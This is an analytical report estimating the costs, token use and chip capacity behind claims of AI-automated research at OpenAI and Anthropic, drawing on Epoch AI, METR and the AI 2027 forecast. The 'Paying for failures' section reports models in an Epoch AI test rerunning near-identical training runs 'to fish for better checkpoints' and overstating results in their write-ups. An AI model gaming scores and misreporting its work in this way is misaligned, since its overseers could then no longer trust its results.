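The cost per agent-hour varies by a factor of about 20, and most of the figures are under $35. The cost per elapsed hour varies by a factor of about a thousand, mainly because the number of agents varies widely. An outsider can therefore estimate the total cost fairly well from how many agents ran and for how long, but estimating it from the result alone is much harder.

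### Paying for failures

The cost of a discovery depends on how many hours it takes as well as the hourly price, and some attempts produce no discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

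The chip time cost thousands of dollars per model. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $6,000 to $9,000. This covers compute for experiments but not the models' own tokens, so it isn't directly comparable to the HAWK bill, which covers tokens but not chip time for experiments. Some of the spending produced no research, because both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups also overstated the results, and people had to check them one by one.

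In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

If each attempt costs $18,000 and only one in ten succeeds, each success costs $180,000 on average. Companies mostly publish their successes, and even for those the reported cost can leave out a lot of the spending. The $18,000 for weak-to-strong supervision seems to cover one team of nine agents. Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine without assigned directions, which did worse, and many earlier runs while developing the system. In OpenAI's campaign, 57% of the output tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, of which OpenAI reports solving only the Euler question.

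Suppose a company announces that its agents completed 100 research projects last year. Those projects would require $1.8 million if each cost as much as the weak-to-strong project, $10 million if each cost as much as the HAWK attack, and $1.5 billion if each cost the $15 million that Willison estimates for OpenAI's whole mathematics campaign. The claim doesn't determine which figure is right, because "a project" can be almost any size. A refutation has to use the lowest plausible requirement, so the company would pass the check if it had $1.8 million to spend.

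### What the tokens went on

One run from the study by Kirgis and colleagues shows that coming up with ideas may account for little of a research project's cost. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, sorted the tokens a Claude Opus 4.7 agent used in that run by activity. The agent's task was to find a way to detect when changes in incoming data make a certain kind of classifier less accurate, without raising false alarms over harmless changes. The token count below evidently excludes most rereading of cached text.

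| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the paper | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 1.6 million | 11% |

Much of the unrelated engineering was the agent working out its permissions and what it could access on its computer. A human operator sent 57 messages during the run, mostly to help with this kind of problem. The share for ideas may be too low, because another copy of Opus 4.7 sorted the main agent's outputs and gave each a single label, so some thinking about solutions could have been counted under other labels. The breakdown also comes from only one run.

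The split is due in good part to the instructions, which required the agent to submit a manuscript that it had reviewed itself and judged good enough for a machine learning conference. A company that wanted only the finding could skip the paper and save about three quarters of these tokens. Two developers doing the same research could therefore differ fourfold in token use purely because of how much they want written down.

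The main agent launched subagents 79 times in this run, and they produced 89% of the tokens generated. A usage log that recorded only the main agent would have missed those tokens, and OpenAI's count of agent-hours may also leave out subagents. Delegation also adds input tokens, because each subagent has to read the background before it can start.

The agent's rereading of its earlier session probably cost more than its writing. The run generated about 13 million tokens, which would cost $325 at the Opus output price of $25 per million. In *TraceLab* the total bill, including rereading, came to $216 per million output tokens. At that ratio this run would have cost about $2,800. The figure depends on how long the agent's sessions grew before the software condensed them into a summary, which it did eight times in this run.

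Harder problems can also require much longer reasoning. The AES agents wrote about 77 times as many tokens as this entire run to produce one result. On Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote at least 148,000 output tokens per agent-hour, more than twice the rate in *TraceLab*. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for tools to finish, and agents working on proofs wait less.

Developers largely choose how many attempts to run in parallel. In a follow-up to the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods that make models less deceptive, and one run on a small model took more than 150 attempts. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Only the best attempt matters, and a developer with spare chips can keep running more for smaller and smaller gains. Two companies could therefore report the same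 result after very different numbers of attempts.

### Falling prices and growing jobs

All of these prices go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

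When a model first reaches some level of performance, the cost of that level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Costs also fell faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than for games, at 7- to 10-fold.

Other measures show much smaller price declines. Louis Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) used more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that individual models' prices fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found that the price per token roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at greater length, and their token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu's results differ from Roodman and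 Bye's partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, which also captures savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's adjustment also depends on the choice of tests. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate, estimated at 0.73 log points, by 0.49 log points.

The table applies these rates to the weak-to-strong project to show what repeating it in December 2026, eight months later, would cost. It treats the whole $18,000 as inference, although the cost of model training would fall more slowly.

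| Assumed yearly fall in price | Cost in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 75-fold (newly reached performance) | $1,000 |
| 13-fold (average for fixed performance) | $3,300 |
| 4.7-fold (performance reached two years ago) | $6,400 |
| 2-fold (quality-adjusted token price) | $11,000 |
| None (price per completed task) | $18,000 |

Developers rarely repeat old projects with old models, though. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 for weak-to-strong supervision and the stronger Mythos Preview for HAWK, and OpenAI used a model still in training for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's researchers were also roughly doubling their spending every month last summer, even as the company cut its prices. The bottom row is therefore probably the better guide to what a developer spends on a project, but a fair attempt to refute a claimed speedup should start from the top row. At $1,000 each, the imaginary company's 100 projects would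 cost $100,000, no more than the HAWK attack alone.

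## How many research agents a chip fleet can run: Epoch AI's estimates and the AI 2027 forecast

To find out how much research a developer could run at once, an outsider has to estimate how many agents its chips can support. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in October 2025 and for the world's supply of new chips in October 2026. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) did it for an imaginary leading company in 2027. The estimates range from hundreds of thousands of agents to nearly two billion, partly because the fleets differ in size, but assumptions about what each agent needs matter at least as much.

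### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's chips process in a day, then divided by the number of tokens equivalent to one human workday.

Working from press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's fleet at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of them, or about 480,000, running models rather than training them or testing ideas. The next steps were:

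```
operations per day   = 480,000 H100-equivalents at 5–30% of peak  = about 10^25
operations per token = 2 × 50–300 billion active parameters       = 100–600 billion
tokens per day       = 10^25 ÷ 100–600 billion                    = roughly 10–100 trillion
```

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 480,000 of them at full speed would do about 8 × 10^25 a day. Real inference runs well below that peak, so Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% of it. Active parameters are the internal numbers a model uses to process any one token, and each needs one multiplication and one addition. OpenAI hasn't published the number of active parameters in GPT-5, its main model at the time, so 50 to 300 billion is a guess.

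Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's daily token count from usage. ChatGPT was handling around 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and API customers added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion, which is plausible given that Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or somewhat over 30 trillion a day. The figure may still underestimate capacity, because usage measures only what customers asked for, and OpenAI's chips might have been able to process more.

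Epoch AI also used two methods to convert tokens into workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. The second method uses software tasks from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

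Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of tokens in a workday. Its range, 240,000 to 8 million, spans a factor of 33, compared with 6 for the share of peak speed, 6 for the size of GPT-5 and less than 2 for the number of chips. If these were independent 90% intervals, the combined interval would be about 78-fold, and the tokens in a workday would account for about two thirds of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Learning OpenAI's exact chip count would hardly narrow the estimate. The published interval is 750-fold, so Epoch AI presumably allowed for token counts outside the range above. Token counts do vary a lot by task; GPT-5 can translate a text, for example, with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take.

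Some earlier researchers divided a fleet's computing speed by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would equal only about 100,000 people. But no one knows the brain's speed precisely, and the method ignores how efficiently a model does a particular job.

### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

Epoch AI's estimate assumes every token takes the same amount of compute, which doesn't work well for agents. In eight active hours, a *TraceLab* agent wrote about 540,000 tokens but processed about 160 million, nearly all of them reread from a cache. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the first number gives 35 million agents, and dividing by the second gives 120,000. Neither answer is right, because a cached token needs far less arithmetic than a new one but still takes up memory. Such rereading is now a large part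 of all AI use. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains the problem by splitting inference into two stages. During prefill, which comes first, the chips process all the new input in parallel, and their arithmetic speed limits the pace. During decoding, the model then writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the session's cache from memory. Decoding speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

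The effect is large for Kimi K2.6, the open model Epoch AI used as its example. Its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so a session of 119,000 tokens, the *TraceLab* median, needs 4.2 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 chip can read 8 terabytes a second, enough to read that cache about 1,900 times. This limits the chip to about 1,900 new tokens a second across all sessions of that length. Epoch AI's 2025 method would give 8,000 to 47,000 tokens a second for the same chip and model. Developers can raise the bandwidth limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. This roughly triples decoding speed, to about 5,700 tokens a second, which is still below the 2025 method's range.

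Agent sessions running at the same time can share each read of the parameters, but each session has its own cache. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a single session with 8,000 tokens of input would get about 1,150 tokens a second from a full rack of 72 GB200 chips. If 869 sessions shared the rack, each would get about 770 tokens a second, and the total would be 580 times as high. Beyond 869 sessions, arithmetic becomes the limit and extra sessions only slow the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this limit at 130 sessions.

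Longer sessions therefore reduce capacity sharply. After adjusting the model to match measured speeds, Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by late 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input per request. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as much. The second figure is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as new, whereas an agent's next call can reuse most of the cache. Long inputs are common, though. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip-benchmarking research firm SemiAnalysis, describes coding sessions in which a tenth of the requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

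H100-equivalents leave out all of this because they measure only 8-bit arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Communication matters because a large model is spread over several chips, which have to exchange data for every token.

The choice of measure changes how fast capacity seems to grow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. An outsider who used a year-old ratio of agents to H100-equivalents would understate the supply by that factor, and by more if software had also improved. Artificial Analysis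 saw better ways of running DeepSeek V4 Pro appear almost daily after its release.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the memory would allow, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

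Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running leading models at the same time. Agents running nonstop would work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a full-time employee, so they would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound because it assumes cheap models.

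These totals imply that each chip can run only one to five agents on a leading model, if Li and Bye used NVIDIA's rate of 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Larger models and longer sessions could explain much of the difference between the leading models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but some of it may be profit. Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among its inputs, and if that cost came from API prices, the developers' margin would overstate the hardware each agent needs.

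Li and Bye also calculated that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current API prices, the agents would generate $2.6 to $5.3 trillion in revenue a year. That works out at $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which revenue figure is paired with which number of agents. The *TraceLab* average of $14.50 and the minimum of $38 implied by OpenAI's figures are within that range, but the $152 from the log-normal estimate of OpenAI's spending is well above it.

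Neither Epoch AI report covers how a particular developer would use its chips. The 2026 estimate also includes hardware that manufacturers may have shipped by the end of 2027 but that data centres may not have installed. The most useful part of the estimate for checking a claim is its ratio of agents to chips, which an outsider can apply to a fleet of known size.

### A million fast copies: the AI 2027 forecast

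Forecasters were already estimating how many copies of an AI model could run before Epoch AI published its reports. *Counting AGIs* quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Dean made a forecast of this kind, which supplied the computing figures for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI of general human-level ability, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

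Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading company would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. These copies would use 6% of its computing, equal to about a million H100s. The detailed table has lower figures, with 600,000 copies writing 430 tokens (about 320 words) a second in the last quarter. Those copies would write 22 trillion tokens a day, close to the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI's inference in 2025.

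In the forecast, 6% is enough because labour is no longer the scarce input. Dean expected that a larger share would leave the company with plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments, so the share of compute for experiments grows from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The number of agents explains little of the forecast speedup. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of copies doubles and each one writes almost twice as fast, while the multiplier on the pace of AI progress rises from 4 to 2,000. Nearly all of that increase comes from assuming that the models become far more capable, and counting chips can't test that assumption.

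### Trading copies for speed

A company can use the same chips to run many slow agents or a few fast ones. Dean worked through both extremes for 1,000 units of a hypothetical future chip running a model with 10 trillion parameters. Each unit has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes a second, which makes it close to a rack of 72 GB300 chips.

| | Many slow agents | Few fast agents |
|---|---|---|
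| Units holding each copy of the parameters | 1 | 10 |
| Agents sharing each copy of the parameters | 440 | 10 |
| Total agents | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast agents are 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the same hardware produces about a fifteenth as many tokens. The difference comes from reading the parameters, which fill 5 terabytes at 4 bits each and which the chips must read in full at every step. The slow arrangement spreads each read over 440 agents, or about 11 gigabytes per agent, while the fast one spreads it over 10, or 500 gigabytes per agent. The slow arrangement also reads 440 caches instead of 10, but with caches included, each token still needs only 36 gigabytes of reading, compared with about 530 in the fast one.

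Measured costs show the same tradeoff over a narrower range. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* gives costs for an open model running on Nvidia's B200 at three speeds. A million tokens cost 5.6 cents at 98 tokens a second per user, 7.3 cents at 151, and 11 cents at 203. Going from the slowest speed to the fastest halved the number of tokens each chip handles and roughly doubled the cost per token.

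Much higher speeds require different hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that OpenAI and other developers are evaluating systems from Cerebras and Groq because ordinary AI chips serve many users well but are less suited to generating a single stream of output very quickly. By Dean's figures, Cerebras's WSE-3 reads memory about 2,600 times as fast as a B200, but it costs $2 to $3 million and holds only 44 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the B200's capacity. A large model would therefore have to be spread over many of them.

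A developer might want faster agents rather than more of them because some research steps can't happen in parallel. An agent can't interpret an experiment until the experiment has finished, and a thousand slow agents can't write one proof a thousand times faster than one. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that progress may hit a limit even with millions of automated researchers, because someone has to divide up their work and put it back together. Faster agents help with that problem only until experiments become the slowest step. Estimating the chips needed for a claimed speedup therefore requires both the number of agents and their speed.

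### The forecast against 2026 data

Several of Dean's assumptions can now be compared with real figures. The last column uses OpenAI's figures where the assumption is about a leading company.

| Assumption | Dean's forecast | Data from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the world's AI computing | 2.25-fold | 3.3-fold since 2022 |
| Leading company's fleet in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents on average | 1.1 million in autumn, 1.74 million at year's end |
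| Its spending on computing in 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion |
| Share of its 2026 computing that runs research agents | 4% | 0.6–4% |
| Length of an agent's session | 20,000 tokens | Median input of 88,000 |
| Speed of each agent | 230 tokens a second in early 2027 | 30–60 for leading commercial models |

If anything, the hardware forecast was too low. The 3.3-fold growth figure, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, covers all AI chips in use. New sales have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but that is still slightly above Dean's rate. The company's expected bandwidth for research agents in late 2027 equals that of about 12,500 GB300 racks. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had already sold 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips across all its customers.

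Dean's assumed session length of 20,000 tokens was too short by a factor of more than four. Dean allowed 25 gigabytes of cache per agent, or 1.25 megabytes per token, and at that rate sessions of 88,000 tokens would cut the 440,000 slow agents to 100,000. But some current models need much less cache. Dean's figure per token is about 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs. The comparison isn't exact, because Kimi K2.6 has only a tenth as many parameters as Dean's model, but its smaller cache would more than offset the longer sessions.

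The speed is the assumption furthest from current practice. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that customers got about 30 to 35 tokens a second from GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer could run its own researchers' agents faster, though the SemiAnalysis prices suggest that each token would then cost more. At 45 tokens a second, an agent writes about 34 words a second, three or four times the 10 words a second that Dean took as human thinking speed. To reach 50 times human speed today, a company would need either special hardware or a much smaller model.

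### The share OpenAI's researchers would need

These estimates make it possible to test OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday directly against its chips. The calculation for 2,000 researchers is short:

```
agent-workdays per day       = 2,000 × 3.1           = 6,200
share of the median estimate = 6,200 ÷ 7 million     = 0.09%
share of the low estimate    = 6,200 ÷ 400,000       = 1.6%
```

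Li and Bye's later estimate leads to a similar result. If the agents' work were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 2,070 agents would be running at any moment. If a GB300 counts as two and a half H100s, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 equal about 700,000 GB300s. At one to five leading-model agents per chip, the whole fleet could run 0.7 to 3.6 million agents, so 2,070 would need 0.06% to 0.3% of it. The true share would be higher because many of OpenAI's chips are older and can run far fewer agents.

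OpenAI's reported spending implies a much larger share. At API prices, the log-normal estimate of the bill for 2,000 researchers is 3.8% of the $50 billion computing commitment for 2026, more than 40 times the 0.09% above. At production cost, it is 1.1% to 1.9%, at least 12 times the 0.09% figure.

Even this comparison understates the conflict, because the two shares are of different totals. The 7 million workers would run on OpenAI's inference chips as of autumn 2025, while the $50 billion pays for all of its computing in a year when the fleet was growing fast. Comparing the cost per workday avoids this problem. OpenAI's 2025 computing budget was about $17 billion. If 44% of it went to inference, the chips that could supply 7 million workdays a day cost about $20 million a day, or roughly $3 per workday. At the log-normal mean of $3,770 a day per researcher, an agent-workday costs about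 $1,200 at API prices and $360 to $610 to produce. So the agents that OpenAI's researchers use seem to cost 130 to 210 times as much as Epoch AI's digital workers.

Part of the gap may come from a difference in units. One of Epoch AI's digital workers does what a human would do in a day, on tasks suited to AI, while an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done. An agent faster than a human would do several digital workdays of work in one agent-workday and use correspondingly more tokens.

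Three other differences could account for most of the rest:

- The log-normal curve may overstate what the heaviest users spend. At the lowest mean that OpenAI's two percentiles allow, an agent-workday costs about $300 at API prices, a quarter as much.
- The researchers probably use more expensive models. Epoch AI priced GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra's.
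- Epoch AI's method leaves out most of the cost of rereading. Epoch AI's later work on agents converts $300 of Claude Opus 4.7 use into about 5 million output tokens, assuming 25 tokens of input for each one of output. That is $60 per million, 2.4 times the price of the output alone. In *TraceLab*, where sessions were much longer, the total was $216 per million, nearly nine times the Opus output price.

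Taking the largest value for each gives a factor of about 170, which would close most or all of the gap. It is unlikely that all three are at their maximum, but they don't have to be. Running agents at twice the usual speed could double the cost again, and the count of agent-hours may omit subagents. If OpenAI's margin on API sales is well above its average, the tokens would also cost less to produce than $360 to $610 per workday.

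Of these explanations, larger models, longer sessions and faster generation would all use more chips per agent and so reduce the number of agents a fleet can run. If they explain the gap, OpenAI's chips could support far fewer than 7 million of the agents its researchers actually use, and the spending-based share is closer to the truth. If the gap instead comes from a high API margin or from overestimating the usage of a few heavy users, the spending overstates the hardware used, and the true share is nearer 0.1%. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the average number of chips its researchers' agents occupy.

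The conflict doesn't change the conclusion about the use OpenAI reported in August, because OpenAI could easily afford even 3.8%. It would matter for a claim 25 times as large, such as 78 agent-workdays of help per day for each of OpenAI's 2,000 researchers. By Epoch AI's median estimate, that much help would take about 2% of OpenAI's inference capacity in autumn 2025. At the August rate per agent-hour, it would cost about $47 billion a year at API prices, nearly everything OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

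## Anthropic's claimed doubling and the AI labour it would take

Anthropic has mostly published how much code its agents write, how much more its staff produce and how fast its models improve, whereas OpenAI published how long its researchers' agents ran. Anthropic's figures come without token or agent-hour counts, so outsiders have to estimate the labour from the results. Estimates of the AI labour needed to double the pace of progress range from about two agent-hours a day per researcher to an amount that no number of agents could supply.

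### Code and self-estimates

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

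The two figures are roughly consistent. Suppose an engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024 and eight in 2026. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the eight units, the engineer still wrote 1.6, more than in 2024. If the engineer wrote no more than in 2024, Claude's share must be at least 87.5%. For each engineer, Claude would then write at least as much code as seven engineers did in 2024, but this doesn't make it as useful as seven engineers. If coding were one of three equally important inputs and the other two stayed the same, output would vary as the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code would only double output.

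In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower". There is good reason to be wary of such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and wording, among other things, and cited its own past research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. The March poll likewise asked people to imagine working without tools they use every day.

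Taken at face value, fourfold output means that AI adds as much work per researcher as three researchers would do without AI. If agents match humans hour for hour, that takes 24 agent-hours per researcher per day, almost exactly what OpenAI reports for its own staff. The requirement rises to 48 agent-hours if researchers discard half of what the agents produce, and to 120 if they discard four fifths.

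Agents can also be much faster than people. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude did in about two hours what would normally take an engineer two to three days. That is 8 to 12 times fewer working hours. At that rate, three worker-equivalents would need two to three agent-hours a day. Anthropic picked this case as an illustration, so the usual speedup is probably lower.

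"Four times as productive" can also mean something stronger than having three extra colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. Redwood Research considered a gain that large "very unlikely". Four people achieve less than one person working four times as fast, because they have to divide the work and keep each other informed. If each doubling of a workforce adds only 50% to its effective labour, matching a fourfold speedup takes nearly 11 workers in place of one, or about 78 agent-hours a day on top of the researcher's own time.

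### METR's estimate of the pace

The evidence for a faster pace comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks from mid-August. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

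The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

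When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could attribute the change to a single jump when Mythos appeared.

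The baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after the release of Claude Code. By then, Anthropic's engineers were already merging more code with Claude's help, so METR's ratio compares heavy AI use with moderate AI use rather than with none. If AI was already adding to the pace in 2025, the ratio understates its total contribution.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is now 1.9 times the baseline, so AI would supply 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the baseline. METR thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out one common explanation, growth in the computing used to train Anthropic's models, because that growth was too slow to explain the change.

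Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to work out how much labour the speedup took. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had no direct access to the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews.

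### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic has its own definition of a doubled pace because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger precautions once AI causes one. The threshold can be reached in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which has no cost limit.

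A dramatic acceleration means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In the July 2026 version of the policy, the baseline is both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. This baseline is at least as demanding as the average pace of 2018–2024. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

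In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same risk report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the twofold threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

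On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it announced in its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had done so. Zinner quotes the passage in which Anthropic bases this decision on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", rather than on the behaviour of its existing models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged in documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

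Anthropic's forecast is hard to check against available compute because Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A shortage of chips today couldn't refute the forecast, since agents working next year would run on the chips available then. METR's estimate is easier to test because it covers a year of research that Anthropic has already done, using computing it has already paid for.

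### From pace to labour

The simplest way to convert pace into labour assumes that pace varies as labour raised to some power *a*, with everything else held constant:

```
pace multiple   = (labour multiple)^a
labour multiple = (pace multiple)^(1/a)

doubled pace, a = 0.5:   2^(1/0.5) = 4
doubled pace, a = 0.3:   2^(1/0.3) = about 10
```

In a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, pace equals labour^a × compute^(1−a), so *a* measures how important labour is compared with experiment compute. At 0.5 the two are equally important. If *a* were 1, doubling labour would double the pace, but it is probably lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and need chips to test their ideas. No one has a good measurement of *a* for AI research, and small changes in it make a large difference to the labour needed.

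The uncertainty in METR's estimate then grows in the conversion. The table gives the labour needed for several of the figures above.

| Pace multiple | Where it comes from | Labour, a = 0.5 | Labour, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR, all developers' models | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.5 | Low end of METR's interval | 2.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 1.72 | AI's share of the 1.9 | 3.0 times | 6.1 times |
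| 1.9 | METR's central estimate | 3.6 times | 8.5 times |
| 2.8 | High end of METR's interval | 7.8 times | 31 times |

The pace at the top of METR's interval is less than twice the pace at the bottom, but it would take 3.5 times as much labour if *a* = 0.5 and 8 times as much if *a* = 0.3.

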